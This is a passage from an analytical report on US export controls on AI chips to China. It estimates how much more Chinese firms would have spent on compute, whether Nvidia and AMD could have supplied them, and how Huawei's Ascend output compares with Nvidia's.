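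Those customers also pay less. Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%. ByteDance cut its price to as little as $0.35 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), while OpenAI charged an average of $5.63 for GPT-5. Analysts expected Alibaba's cloud unit to earn an operating margin of 9.2% in 2027, less than a quarter of the margin Amazon's cloud unit earned. With margins that low, a board may reasonably prefer to return cash to shareholders rather than spend it on chips, even if it could buy as many as it wanted.

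Returns have since improved. Alibaba's cloud margin reached 12% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 7.2% a year earlier, according to 华尔街见闻's *把 677 亿押进算力、回购按下暂停键，阿里赌一场三年回本* ("Alibaba bets 67.7 billion on compute, pauses buybacks and expects to recoup it in three years"). The next quarter's results imply a margin of 14.5% (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, "Cloud profits double"). Alibaba has merged its chip unit into the cloud business, so the new margins are not strictly comparable with the old forecast. Still, weak cloud profits explain spending in 2024 better than in 2026.

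Start-ups are more clearly short of money. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion, while all Chinese AI start-ups together raised about $16 billion. Start-ups rent most of their compute, so their funding affects how much compute the cloud companies expect to sell and therefore how much they build.

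Idle data centers are further evidence of weak demand. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was going unused. Local governments and companies new to the business had built many of these sites, evidently with enough funding but too few customers. Lee reports that Beijing is nevertheless considering a further 2 trillion yuan of data-center investment over five years. That is about $60 billion a year, roughly what the large Chinese technology companies spent in 2025. State money on that scale could offset much of the lack of private capital, but it could also add more unused capacity.

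### The case that chips were the limit

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem and that the embargo on advanced chips was. This contradicts how Jinduan uses DeepSeek as an example. The company's efficiency shows that it could do a lot with few chips, but not that it had enough. DeepSeek is not a typical start-up, though, because Liang's hedge fund paid for it and he did not depend on venture investors.

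Other companies were short of compute in the same year. In June 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were asking heavy corporate users of their models to wait in line, and the video platform Kuaishou limited the number of people who could test its video generator (Lim (2024), in *China’s AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*). Data centers in China sat empty at almost the same time, so the idle capacity was evidently either unsuited to these companies' needs or somewhere they couldn't use it.

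By 2026 Chinese firms were generally short of chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in May, "There isn't a single card on our service that is idle." BitcoinEthereumNews' *Alibaba and Tencent increase AI spending amid chip shortages* (2026) also reports that James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, promised to increase capex substantially, mainly in the second half of the year, when he expected more Chinese-designed chips. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that a group of writers who toured Chinese labs heard similar complaints.

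Executives' statements about the controls are weak evidence by themselves. In January 2026, senior people at Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Zhipu publicly blamed US controls for holding them back. One analyst quoted in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) suspected that they were lobbying Beijing to let them import H200s. Blaming the controls also gives executives a convenient answer when investors ask why their company is behind.

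Financial records are stronger evidence of what Chinese firms could have paid for. Alibaba held 474.5 billion yuan ($70 billion) in cash and other liquid investments in June 2026, according to its quarterly results (阿里巴巴, *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告*, 2026). ByteDance earned about $50 billion in 2025. When it sought a $20 billion loan in 2026, banks offered more than $30 billion, and it paid 0.68 percentage points over the benchmark rate, down from 0.85 on its previous loan (Dina, *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*, 2026).

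Tencent's buybacks also suggest that it was not short of capital, since a company that returns 168 billion yuan to shareholders and lenders has money to invest. Tencent may not have wanted more chips, or it may have been unable to buy them, and the payouts don't show which. Alibaba suspended buybacks in 2026 as its capex rose, which at least shows that companies redirect this money when they find something to spend it on.

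ByteDance's plans are rare evidence of how much more a company would have spent on chips if it could have bought better ones. It planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if it could buy the H200, according to a Reuters report relayed in GMT8 Press' *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan*. Its preliminary budget for all AI processors was 85 billion yuan. Access to the H200 would therefore have raised its chip spending by at least 18%, and by more if it had kept buying Chinese chips. But the two figures come from separate reports and may describe different versions of the plan.

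### How spending moved when supply changed

The controls were not the main reason for Chinese firms' low capex. These firms had smaller budgets than American companies because they served smaller markets. In 2020, when Chinese firms could still buy any Nvidia chip, American companies outspent them by a factor of 6. Chinese cloud companies' orders also fell in mid-2022, before the first rule that October.

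The factor, measured the same way, has since doubled to about 12. The export controls could explain at most this doubling, and probably not all of it, because the American AI boom began at about the same time and Chinese internet companies were only then coming out of a long regulatory crackdown.

The H20 ban of April 2025 is a closer test. Tencent's capex averaged about 23 billion yuan a quarter in the first half of 2025, then fell to 13.0 billion in the third quarter and recovered to 19.6 billion in the fourth. Tencent had said that its capex for the year would be a "low teens" percentage of revenue, but it came to about 10.5%. Alibaba's capex fell from 38.7 billion yuan in the second quarter to 31.5 billion in the third. American spending was rising quickly at the time.

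Some of this drop occurred because firms bought H20s early, which moved capex from the second half of the year to the first. Alibaba also says its capex varies with its purchasing cycle (东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026), a report on its latest quarter). Tencent's failure to reach its full-year target is better evidence, because early buying within the year does not change the annual total.

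Tencent's spending rose sharply when supply recovered. Mitchell had linked its 2026 budget to the arrival of Chinese chips in the second half of the year, and quarterly capex went from 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter to 81.4 billion in the third. Tencent's third-quarter results show revenue up 8% from a year earlier and adjusted operating profit down 6%, while capex rose from 7% of revenue to 39%. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft spent an average of 21% of their sales on capex in 2025. So a shortage of cash cannot explain why Tencent had spent so little the year before.

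Better chip supply cannot explain all of the growth in 2026. Demand also rose, with Tencent's new AI agent for office work, WorkBuddy, now processing more than 100 trillion tokens a day and Alibaba's cloud revenue growing by 53% a year. Both companies also paid higher prices for components, so some of their extra spending bought no extra compute.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 changed supply while demand for AI was still strong. The day before it took effect, Tencent's managers told analysts that spending would stay near its peak through 2027 (Yicai Global, *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*, 2026). Two weeks later, one person familiar with the matter expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026, and three expected AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026).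 Alibaba said it might lower its target of 20 gigawatts of data-center capacity.

Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, but those suppliers cannot keep up with demand. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, is running at 98% of capacity and that customers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips. Money companies had set aside for foreign compute may therefore go unspent.

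Financing also depends on chip supply. Kok and colleagues report that bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that was to serve ByteDance. The US rule was the reason, though the missing loan would look like a lack of capital in a table of causes. US controls also explain some of the weak returns in the Reuters argument, since Reuters lists the cost of using slower chips among the things that reduce Chinese cloud profits.

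The large companies' budgets were small before the controls because their markets were small. In 2025, chip supply held their spending below what they could afford. Lack of money limited start-ups throughout, though better access to chips would have made some of them easier to fund.

### How much more they could have spent

The smallest plausible increase for 2025 comes from removing the dip in spending after the H20 ban. If Tencent had kept up its first-half pace for the rest of the year and Alibaba had spent as much in the third quarter as in the second, they would have spent another 21 billion yuan ($3 billion), raising the Chinese total from $57 billion to $60 billion.

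Two calculations suggest an upper limit of about $90 billion on Chinese companies' capex. The first assumes they would have spent 21% of revenue on capex, the same share as Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Tencent and Alibaba had combined revenue of about 1.7 trillion yuan in 2025, and ByteDance had roughly $190 billion, judging by its later profit and growth figures, so the three would have spent about $91 billion. The second assumes the 2020 ratio of 6 still held, which gives $71 billion for the companies in Jinduan's sample, or $92 billion with ByteDance.

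Chinese companies could have financed $90 billion in 2025, since they are on course to spend well over that in 2026, but they probably would not have wanted to. Unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips would not have given them Amazon's foreign customers or stopped the price war at home. A reasonable central estimate is $75 billion, halfway between the two limits, though choosing the midpoint is a judgment.

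The table applies the middle inputs, with 45% of capex spent on accelerators at $18,000 per H100e.

| Chinese capex in 2025 | Share of US capex | Compute bought, in H100e | Share of Nvidia's computing revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $57 billion (actual) | 13% | 1.4 million | 16% |
| $60 billion | 14% | 1.5 million | 17% |
| $75 billion | 18% | 1.9 million | 21% |
| $90 billion | 21% | 2.3 million | 25% |

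Even in the highest row, Chinese companies' spending is about a fifth of American spending. The last column assumes that all accelerator spending would have gone to Nvidia. Chinese firms would have kept buying some domestic chips and developing their own, so their share of Nvidia's revenue would have been lower than shown.

Chinese companies have less room for extra spending in 2026 because their capex has caught up with their earnings. Alibaba's free cash flow was minus 44.7 billion yuan in the second quarter and minus 34.5 billion in the third. ByteDance's net profit margin has fallen from 26% in 2023 to about 16.7%, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) ("ByteDance's profit falls in the first half of 2026 as it invests more in AI"). If ByteDance spent the full $70 billion instead of about $45 billion, the Chinese total would rise from $118 billion to about $143 billion,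 or from 15% to 18% of American spending. Alibaba's reserves could cover more than ten quarters of cash outflow at the second-quarter rate, so these companies still have money to draw on, but they can no longer pay for more chips out of current income.

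## Whether Nvidia and AMD could have supplied the chips

In 2025 Chinese technology companies had enough money for about 1.4 million H100e of unrestricted chips, but they could have bought that many only if Nvidia or AMD had them to sell. Since mid-2023, customers have usually wanted more accelerators than the two companies could deliver. Supplying China would therefore have meant delivering fewer chips to other buyers, and Chinese firms would probably have received fewer than they ordered.

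### What limited output, and when

Nvidia and AMD design accelerators but do not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors and mounts each one beside its stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. An accelerator needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits output.

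Supply was not the main limit when the controls began in October 2022, before the AI boom. Packaging became the limit in 2023. That September, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet about 80% of its customers' packaging needs and expected the shortage to last another year and a half. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also ran short. In May 2024, SK Hynix, the largest maker, said it had sold all of its HBM output for 2024 and nearly all for 2025.

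Packaging stayed scarce for longer than Liu expected. According to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), TSMC executives said in 2025 that CoWoS capacity was sold out through that year and into 2026. Processors had also become scarce. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive said demand for its 3-nanometer wafers, the silicon discs that hold the newest processors, was three times capacity. All three memory makers had sold their 2026 output, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of demand.

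AMD could not have relieved the shortage, because it needs the same inputs as Nvidia. It had trouble selling its MI325X, which reached the market about a year after Nvidia's competing H200, so it could perhaps have sold some to China without turning other customers away. But AMD sold only about 79,000 of them, or roughly 100,000 H100e, through late 2025.

### Chips for China used the same capacity

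The chips Nvidia designed for China also needed scarce packaging and memory. The H800 had practically the same package and memory as the H100. The H20 used the same kind of package and had six stacks of HBM, compared with five working stacks on a standard H100. The 1.6 million H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold therefore competed directly with the H100 for these inputs. The A800 used similar packaging but older memory.

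An H20 used as much packaging capacity as an H100 but had far less throughput. Chinese firms bought 962,000 H20s in 2024, equivalent to only 144,000 H100s. Nvidia could have used the same packaging capacity to make 962,000 H100s. Chinese firms could have bought 410,000 of them with the money they spent on H20s, leaving about 550,000 for other buyers. The October 2023 rule may therefore have reduced American purchases as well as Chinese ones while packaging was scarce. The 550,000 is an upper limit because Nvidia may have made some H20s from processors with too many defects for an H100.

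Huang's February 2024 remark about fair allocation implies that selling more chips to one customer meant selling fewer to others. But in September 2025 Nvidia publicly denied that H20 sales had reduced its supply of any other product. The denial was more plausible by then, because American buyers had moved on to Blackwell chips, which use a different version of CoWoS from the H20.

Nvidia's decisions in 2026 are better evidence of a trade-off between supplying China and supplying American customers. IFP cites reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March, then stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. It moved the freed capacity to Vera Rubin, its newest generation of chips, to meet American demand. Later that month, Huang said H200 production would restart.

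### One year with fixed and with growing supply

A simple market model shows how much these limits matter. Let S be the compute Nvidia sells in a year, C Chinese purchases, O everyone else's purchases, and P the price of one H100e. Without the controls, the price settles where

S(P) = C(P) + O(P).

Suppose every buyer has a fixed budget, so purchases fall in proportion as the price rises. Let η be the supply response, meaning that a 1% higher price brings out η% more supply. If Chinese demand multiplies total demand at the old price P₀ by a factor k, the new price is

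P = P₀ × k^(1 ÷ (1 + η)).

The example uses rounded figures for Nvidia's fiscal 2026, which is roughly calendar 2025. Nvidia sold 9.0 million H100e at about $18,000 each. Chinese buyers got about 0.6 million of these, mostly through smugglers, and other buyers got 8.4 million. The example follows IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) in assuming that three-quarters of the chips not sold to China go to the United States. It also assumes that without the controls, Chinese firms would want 1.5 million H100e at the same price. Total demand would then be 9.9 million, with China accounting for 15% of it, so k is 1.1.

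Amounts are in millions of H100e.

| Case | Total supply | China | United States | Other countries | Price per H100e | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With controls | 9.0 | 0.60 | 6.30 | 2.10 | $18,000 | 10.5 |
| No controls, fixed supply (η = 0) | 9.0 | 1.36 | 5.73 | 1.91 | $19,800 | 4.2 |
| No controls, some response (η = 1) | 9.4 | 1.43 | 6.01 | 2.00 | $18,900 | 4.2 |
| No controls, supply meets all demand | 9.9 | 1.50 | 6.30 | 2.10 | $18,000 | 4.2 |
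| No controls, fixed supply and price, existing shortage | 9.0 | 1.19 | 5.86 | 1.95 | $18,000 | 4.9 |

The last row assumes rationing because Nvidia has often rationed chips instead of raising prices. The average price of an H100 fell between 2023 and 2024, even though customers were waiting for deliveries. The row assumes that Nvidia could fill only 85% of other buyers' orders before Chinese demand was added, and that it then fills the same percentage of each buyer's orders. The 85% comes from the fiscal 2028 outlook in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double, but the company had supply for growth of only about 70%, enough to meet about 85% of demand (1.7/2.0). If customers inflated their forecasts, the real shortage was smaller.

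Fixed supply lowers Chinese purchases by only 9% if prices adjust, because all buyers share the shortage and Chinese firms are a small part of the market. If chips are already scarce and prices are fixed, the reduction is 21%. These reductions apply mainly to the estimates based on capital spending, which assume that Nvidia fills every order. At worst, the 1.4 million H100e that actual 2025 budgets would have bought falls to about 1.1 million, and the 1.9 million from a $75 billion budget falls to about 1.5 million. The sales trend needs less correction because China's share of past sales already reflects how Nvidia divided scarce chips.

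### Why the ratio moves twice

If supply is fixed, most of the chips Chinese firms gain are chips American buyers lose, and both changes lower the US-to-China ratio. In the second row of the table, Chinese firms gain 0.76 million H100e, which alone would lower the ratio from 10.5 to 4.6. American buyers lose 0.57 million of that amount, which lowers the ratio further, to 4.2. If supply meets all demand, American buyers lose nothing but Chinese firms gain more, and the ratio is again 4.2. The two results match only because the model assumes that higher prices reduce both sides' purchases by the same proportion.

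IFP's scenarios for 2026 instead assume that Chinese firms buy the same amount of the B30A, a proposed half-size Blackwell chip for China, whether or not supply can expand.

| IFP scenario for 2026 | US-to-China ratio, supply expands | US-to-China ratio, supply fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |

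The drop from 4.0 to 3.3 comes entirely from American losses. IFP's fixed-supply cases in effect assume that Chinese buyers get their chips first. That would make sense if Beijing subsidized purchases heavily, but not if Nvidia shared its chips evenly. Both purchase levels are also above the 10% to 20% range that best fits past sales.

The effect on total US holdings would have been small. With a 15% share of Nvidia's sales, Chinese firms would have bought 2.2 million H100e by January 2026, compared with the 0.9 to 1.1 million they actually acquired. If all the additional chips had come out of other buyers' purchases, three-quarters of them from American buyers, US holdings would have been 0.8 to 1.0 million H100e lower. That is 5% to 6% of what the five largest American cloud companies owned.

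### Would a Chinese market have brought capacity sooner?

The main objection to assuming fixed supply is that suppliers plan capacity around the demand they expect. Large customers reserve TSMC's capacity two to three years ahead, and some pay in advance. If Nvidia had been sure of its Chinese sales, it could have reserved more capacity. Instead, the controls made Chinese demand risky to rely on, as Nvidia's losses on the H20 showed.

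Suppliers would have needed only a few months of extra growth to serve China as well. Supplying China with 15% of the total without reducing anyone else's deliveries would have required 17.6% more output. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the amount of compute added worldwide in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. At that rate, output grows by 17.6% in about two months. Part of this growth came from better chips rather than more factories, so the 70% annual growth in large cloud companies' capital spending may be a fairer guide. At that slower rate, the same increase takes just under four months.

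The argument that Chinese demand would have led suppliers to expand is weak for 2023 and 2024. TSMC would have had to start expanding in 2022, when Chinese orders were falling and were worth only about $2 billion a year to Nvidia. Once the boom began, suppliers already had ample reason to expand because of other customers' orders, and they were limited by how fast they could install equipment, so a few billion dollars more from China would have made little difference.

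The argument is stronger from 2025 on, because suppliers had had time to respond by then. Even when factories are full, chipmakers can also increase the supply of AI chips by moving capacity from other products. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI chips would use about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which leaves less for phones and computers. Nvidia was expected to cut production of some gaming chips by 30% to 40% to free memory.

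Nvidia's supply can grow faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Nvidia uses about 60% of TSMC's advanced packaging, and Google and Amazon need much of the rest for their own AI chips. If Nvidia had obtained more packaging to serve China, some of it would have come from Google and Amazon, which are also American companies.

Fixed supply is the better assumption for 2023 and 2024, and partial expansion is more realistic for 2025. Full expansion in every year would raise the estimate for a 15% share from 2.2 million H100e to at most 2.6 million.

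### The supply condition in the January 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule gives American buyers legal priority through a certification it requires from H200 exporters. The certification protects US orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, including gaming chips, and foundry capacity for any similar or better chip meant for use in the United States. The rule does not specify how officials should verify the certification, so IFP proposed a test that treats existing stock and new production separately.

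Selling existing stock to China takes chips from American customers only if an American customer would have bought them at the price offered to China. IFP found little public evidence of such demand. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and its combined sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. However, Chinese buyers were reportedly offered H200s at $27,000, while online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000, so some American firms might have wanted them at the Chinese price.

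The stockpile of 700,000 H200s equals 700,000 H100e, nearly half of what Chinese firms are assumed to want in the one-year example. Nvidia could have sold these chips to China in late 2025 with little effect on other buyers, even while its newest chips were scarce.

Making new chips for China takes capacity from American customers if the chips share an input with chips for the United States, that input is scarce, and American buyers would otherwise have received it. IFP judged that new H200s very likely met all three conditions in 2026. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM, and Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks of the same type. If this memory is the only limit on production and its supply cannot grow, each H200 made for China means 0.75 fewer B200s for the United States. Since a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200, the United States loses 1.7 times as much compute as China gains.

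The 1.7 figure is a maximum, since any growth in memory supply reduces the loss. It also applies only when Chinese firms have to buy an older chip. Without chip controls, they could have bought B200s themselves, and each H100e they gained would have taken at most one H100e from other buyers. Limited sales of older chips can therefore reduce American buyers' compute more, for each unit China gains, than unrestricted sales would. Removing the chip controls would also remove American buyers' priority, so Nvidia could divide its chips as it liked.

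### What limits supply in late 2026

Memory is the clearest limit in late 2026, though other inputs are scarce too. On Nvidia's August earnings call, Colette Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said supply would remain a bottleneck at least through fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. Huang, then chief executive, declined to rank the constraints and said the entire supply chain was "challenged".

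Nvidia's purchases also suggest that memory is a bottleneck. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, according to Manufacturing Dive. Most of the increase was to secure memory for the coming years, as 권 and 황 (2026) report in *엔비디아 "내년 매출 70% 성장"…메모리 병목에도 AI 수요 자신* ("Nvidia expects sales to grow 70% next year"). SK Hynix and Micron do not expect their new HBM factories to reach mass production before 2027.

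Higher prices and larger orders have so far brought little extra supply for the coming year. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% in 2026. By November, Nvidia's commitments had reached $390 billion (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Yet the company raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 only from 70% to about 75% (Kerravala 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). That adds about 3% to expected revenue, not counting any increase in the fiscal 2027 base, and price increases may account for some of it. The commitments run over several years, so more of the extra supply may come later.

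Nvidia attributes the gap between 70% and 100% growth to its own supply, so if Washington lifted the chip controls now, most of the newest chips that Chinese firms bought before early 2028 would otherwise have gone to other customers. Data centers also limit how many chips companies can install, since Huang said that finding land, power and buildings often takes two or three years. If American companies had nowhere to install more chips, additional sales to China would not reduce the number they could use.

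## Chinese-made chips in a world without controls

Removing the controls would have affected Chinese chipmakers in two opposite ways. In counterfactual A, Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers would have competed against Nvidia's best products and sold less. In counterfactual B, they could also have used foreign factories, tools and memory to make more and better chips.

### Actual output and the foreign parts in it

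According to the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and was on course for 805,000 in 2025. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave Congress a much lower figure for 2025, 200,000. The SemiAnalysis figure is more credible because it nearly matches IDC's count of Huawei's shipments. IDC put shipments by all Chinese vendors at 1.65 million cards, or 41% of the Chinese market (Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*).

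Many of these chips were designed in China but manufactured abroad. Huawei had been cut off from TSMC since 2020, but McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) in 2023 and 2024 that ended up with Huawei. The orders came through Sophgo, a Chinese firm that Epoch AI describes as a shell company. TSMC says it complied with the rules and has stopped supplying Sophgo. An Ascend 910B contains one of these dies and a 910C contains two, so the 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs that ChinaTalk counts through 2025 contain 1.9 million dies. TSMC's deliveries could have covered all of them.

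Huawei's HBM was also foreign. The US announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, with full compliance required by December 31. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, out of a total of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Including other suppliers, Chinese firms obtained 13 million stacks, which Patel and colleagues consider enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this stockpile in 2026. Its median estimate for the year is 1.5 million Ascend chips, or 880,000 H100e. In the last column below, a 910C counts as 0.76 H100e and a 950 as 0.5.

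| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026. The table's figure for Ascends with Chinese HBM is almost the same. Huawei's total is five times higher because it designed the 950PR to work without HBM and because its foreign stock lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. The 910C figure may be too low, though. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put cumulative 910C sales at 907,000 by the end of March 2026. That is 257,000 more than ChinaTalk's count,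 so either Huawei sold more than half of its 2026 supply in one quarter or the earlier count missed some chips.

The new 950 is slower than the 910C, probably because Huawei now depends on the Chinese foundry SMIC. The share of dies that work, Y, falls exponentially with their area:

Y = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the 910C's dies of about 665 square millimeters would have a yield of 18%, and the 950's dies of about 400 would have a yield of 35%. Huawei evidently gave up speed to get more working chips.

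Other Chinese designers add little compute. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026. If Huawei makes 1.5 million, the other vendors would make about 620,000, equivalent to 100,000 to 160,000 H100e if they are as fast as those vendors' earlier chips. Total Chinese output would then be about 1.0 million H100e in 2026 and 1.9 million since production began. Adding 0.5 million H100e of legal imports gives 2.4 million, close to the Institute for Progress figure of 2.5 million. That figure had seemed too high when compared with a much lower estimate of Huawei's output.

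### Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's

Even the higher estimates put Huawei's output at a few percent of Nvidia's.

| Source | Year | Assumption about Huawei | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | 2025 | 800,000 chips | about 5% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips, memory from all sources | under 4%, at most 6% |
| McGuire | 2027 | 2 million chips | 1% |
| McGuire | 2027 | 4 million chips | 2% |
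| Epoch AI | 2028 | Chinese HBM only | about 1% |
| Epoch AI | 2028 | Ten times as much smuggled as Chinese HBM | about 11% |

Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in 2026. Nvidia's revenue and the B300's price imply only about 17 million, probably because the newer Rubin chips provide more compute per dollar than the B300. Huawei's share would be about 5% on that basis.

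The shares fall more because Nvidia grows than because Huawei declines. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could still make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028. For 2030, Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Huawei has sped up its roadmap without solving the supply problem. In September 2026 it moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) ("China's Nvidia? Huawei says its AI chip will arrive early") reports that rotating chairman Eric Xu said at the same event that capacity was too tight to meet even Chinese demand. Huawei also cut the largest planned system of 960s from 15,488 chips to 4,096.

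### Sales lost to Nvidia in counterfactual A

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Nvidia claimed its share was 95%. Blablová and Rahman also examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western chips.

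Software explains part of this preference. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, which is more than a decade older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Developers describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Price would also have favored Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman conclude that the 910B and the H100 offered equal throughput per dollar, but they use an H100 price of $44,000. Epoch AI's average H100 price for 2024 is $28,200, which makes the H100 much cheaper per unit of compute than the 910B. The 950DT's price below is Epoch AI's assumption.

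| Chip | Price | Per H100e | Per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | $16,000 | $48,000 | $10,000 |
| H100, 2024 | $28,200 | $28,200 | $8,400 |
| Ascend 950DT, 2026 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| B300, 2026 | $40,000 | $17,000 | $5,000 |

An unrestricted Nvidia H100 was the better purchase for both training and inference. By 2026 Huawei matches Nvidia on bandwidth, so its 950DT might have kept some inference customers even in an open market.

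If Chinese chips had kept a 5% market share, they would have supplied about 0.1 million H100e by the end of 2025. That assumes Chinese firms also bought 2.2 million H100e from Nvidia, the amount implied by 15% of Nvidia's sales. Chips designed by Alibaba and Baidu alone account for about 0.1 million H100e. Both companies would have had reason to keep developing chips, as Google does despite full access to Nvidia's.

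Nvidia's shortages could have left Chinese designers with a larger market. If the 2.2 million H100e had met only 85% of Chinese orders, another 0.4 million would have gone unfilled. Chinese chips might have filled that gap, bringing their contribution to about 0.5 million H100e. State-owned buyers might also have preferred Chinese chips regardless of price, but probably not on a large scale while Nvidia held 90% of the market.

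Without export controls, Nvidia would have displaced 0.4 to 0.8 million of the 0.9 million H100e that Chinese designers sold through 2025. The Chinese designers' customers would not have lost compute. Buyers spent roughly $14 billion on Huawei chips in 2025 and got about 0.55 million H100e. At $18,000 per H100e, the same money would have bought nearly 0.8 million from Nvidia.

### Foundries, tools and memory in counterfactual B

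AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), by Chris Miller, makes the most ambitious claim about B, which is that SMIC could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. In its scenario, SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. These machines print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML can supply them. Beijing would then have increased its subsidies, and Western competitors would have invested less because they expected SMIC to drive down profits. Chinese memory makers would also have benefited from better tools.

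SMIC reportedly placed the lost order for a chipmaking machine in April 2018, and the Dutch government at first granted an export licence, according to Silicon UK's *US ‘Pressured’ Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*. The US government could not block the sale directly because an audit found that US-made parts accounted for less than 25% of the machine's value, so it pressed the Dutch government to block it (Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*).

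The later steps are less certain, because an EUV machine alone is not enough to make AI chips in volume. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Government Pressured Dutch Officials Against Giving Chinese Access to 7nm EUV*, researchers spent more than a decade developing the technology before TSMC and Samsung used it for 7-nanometer chips. SMIC would have skipped most of that work by buying a finished machine, but it would still have had to build a production process around it. If that had taken five years from the first delivery, EUV would have added nothing before 2024. Samsung and Intel both have EUV machines and neither has become a major producer of AI chips, so a small output might have been enough for second place among AI chip producers.

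The argument is also stronger if Huawei remains cut off from TSMC. In B, Huawei can use TSMC, which it has strongly preferred, judging by the dies it obtained there even after the ban. SMIC would have had better tools but might have lost Huawei, the customer that now gives it the most reason to make AI chips.

Before 2020, access to TSMC gave Huawei a fast chip but not a large market. Its first Ascend 910, released in 2019, performed 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 125 trillion for Nvidia's V100 and 312 trillion for the A100, released in 2020. *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China*, a Caixin article reposted by Global Neighbours, reports that plans to increase production collapsed when the sanctions came. Huawei had only about a year to win customers, so its record before 2020 cannot show how it would have done by 2025, but that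 record counts against assuming that a competitive chip would have quickly displaced Nvidia.

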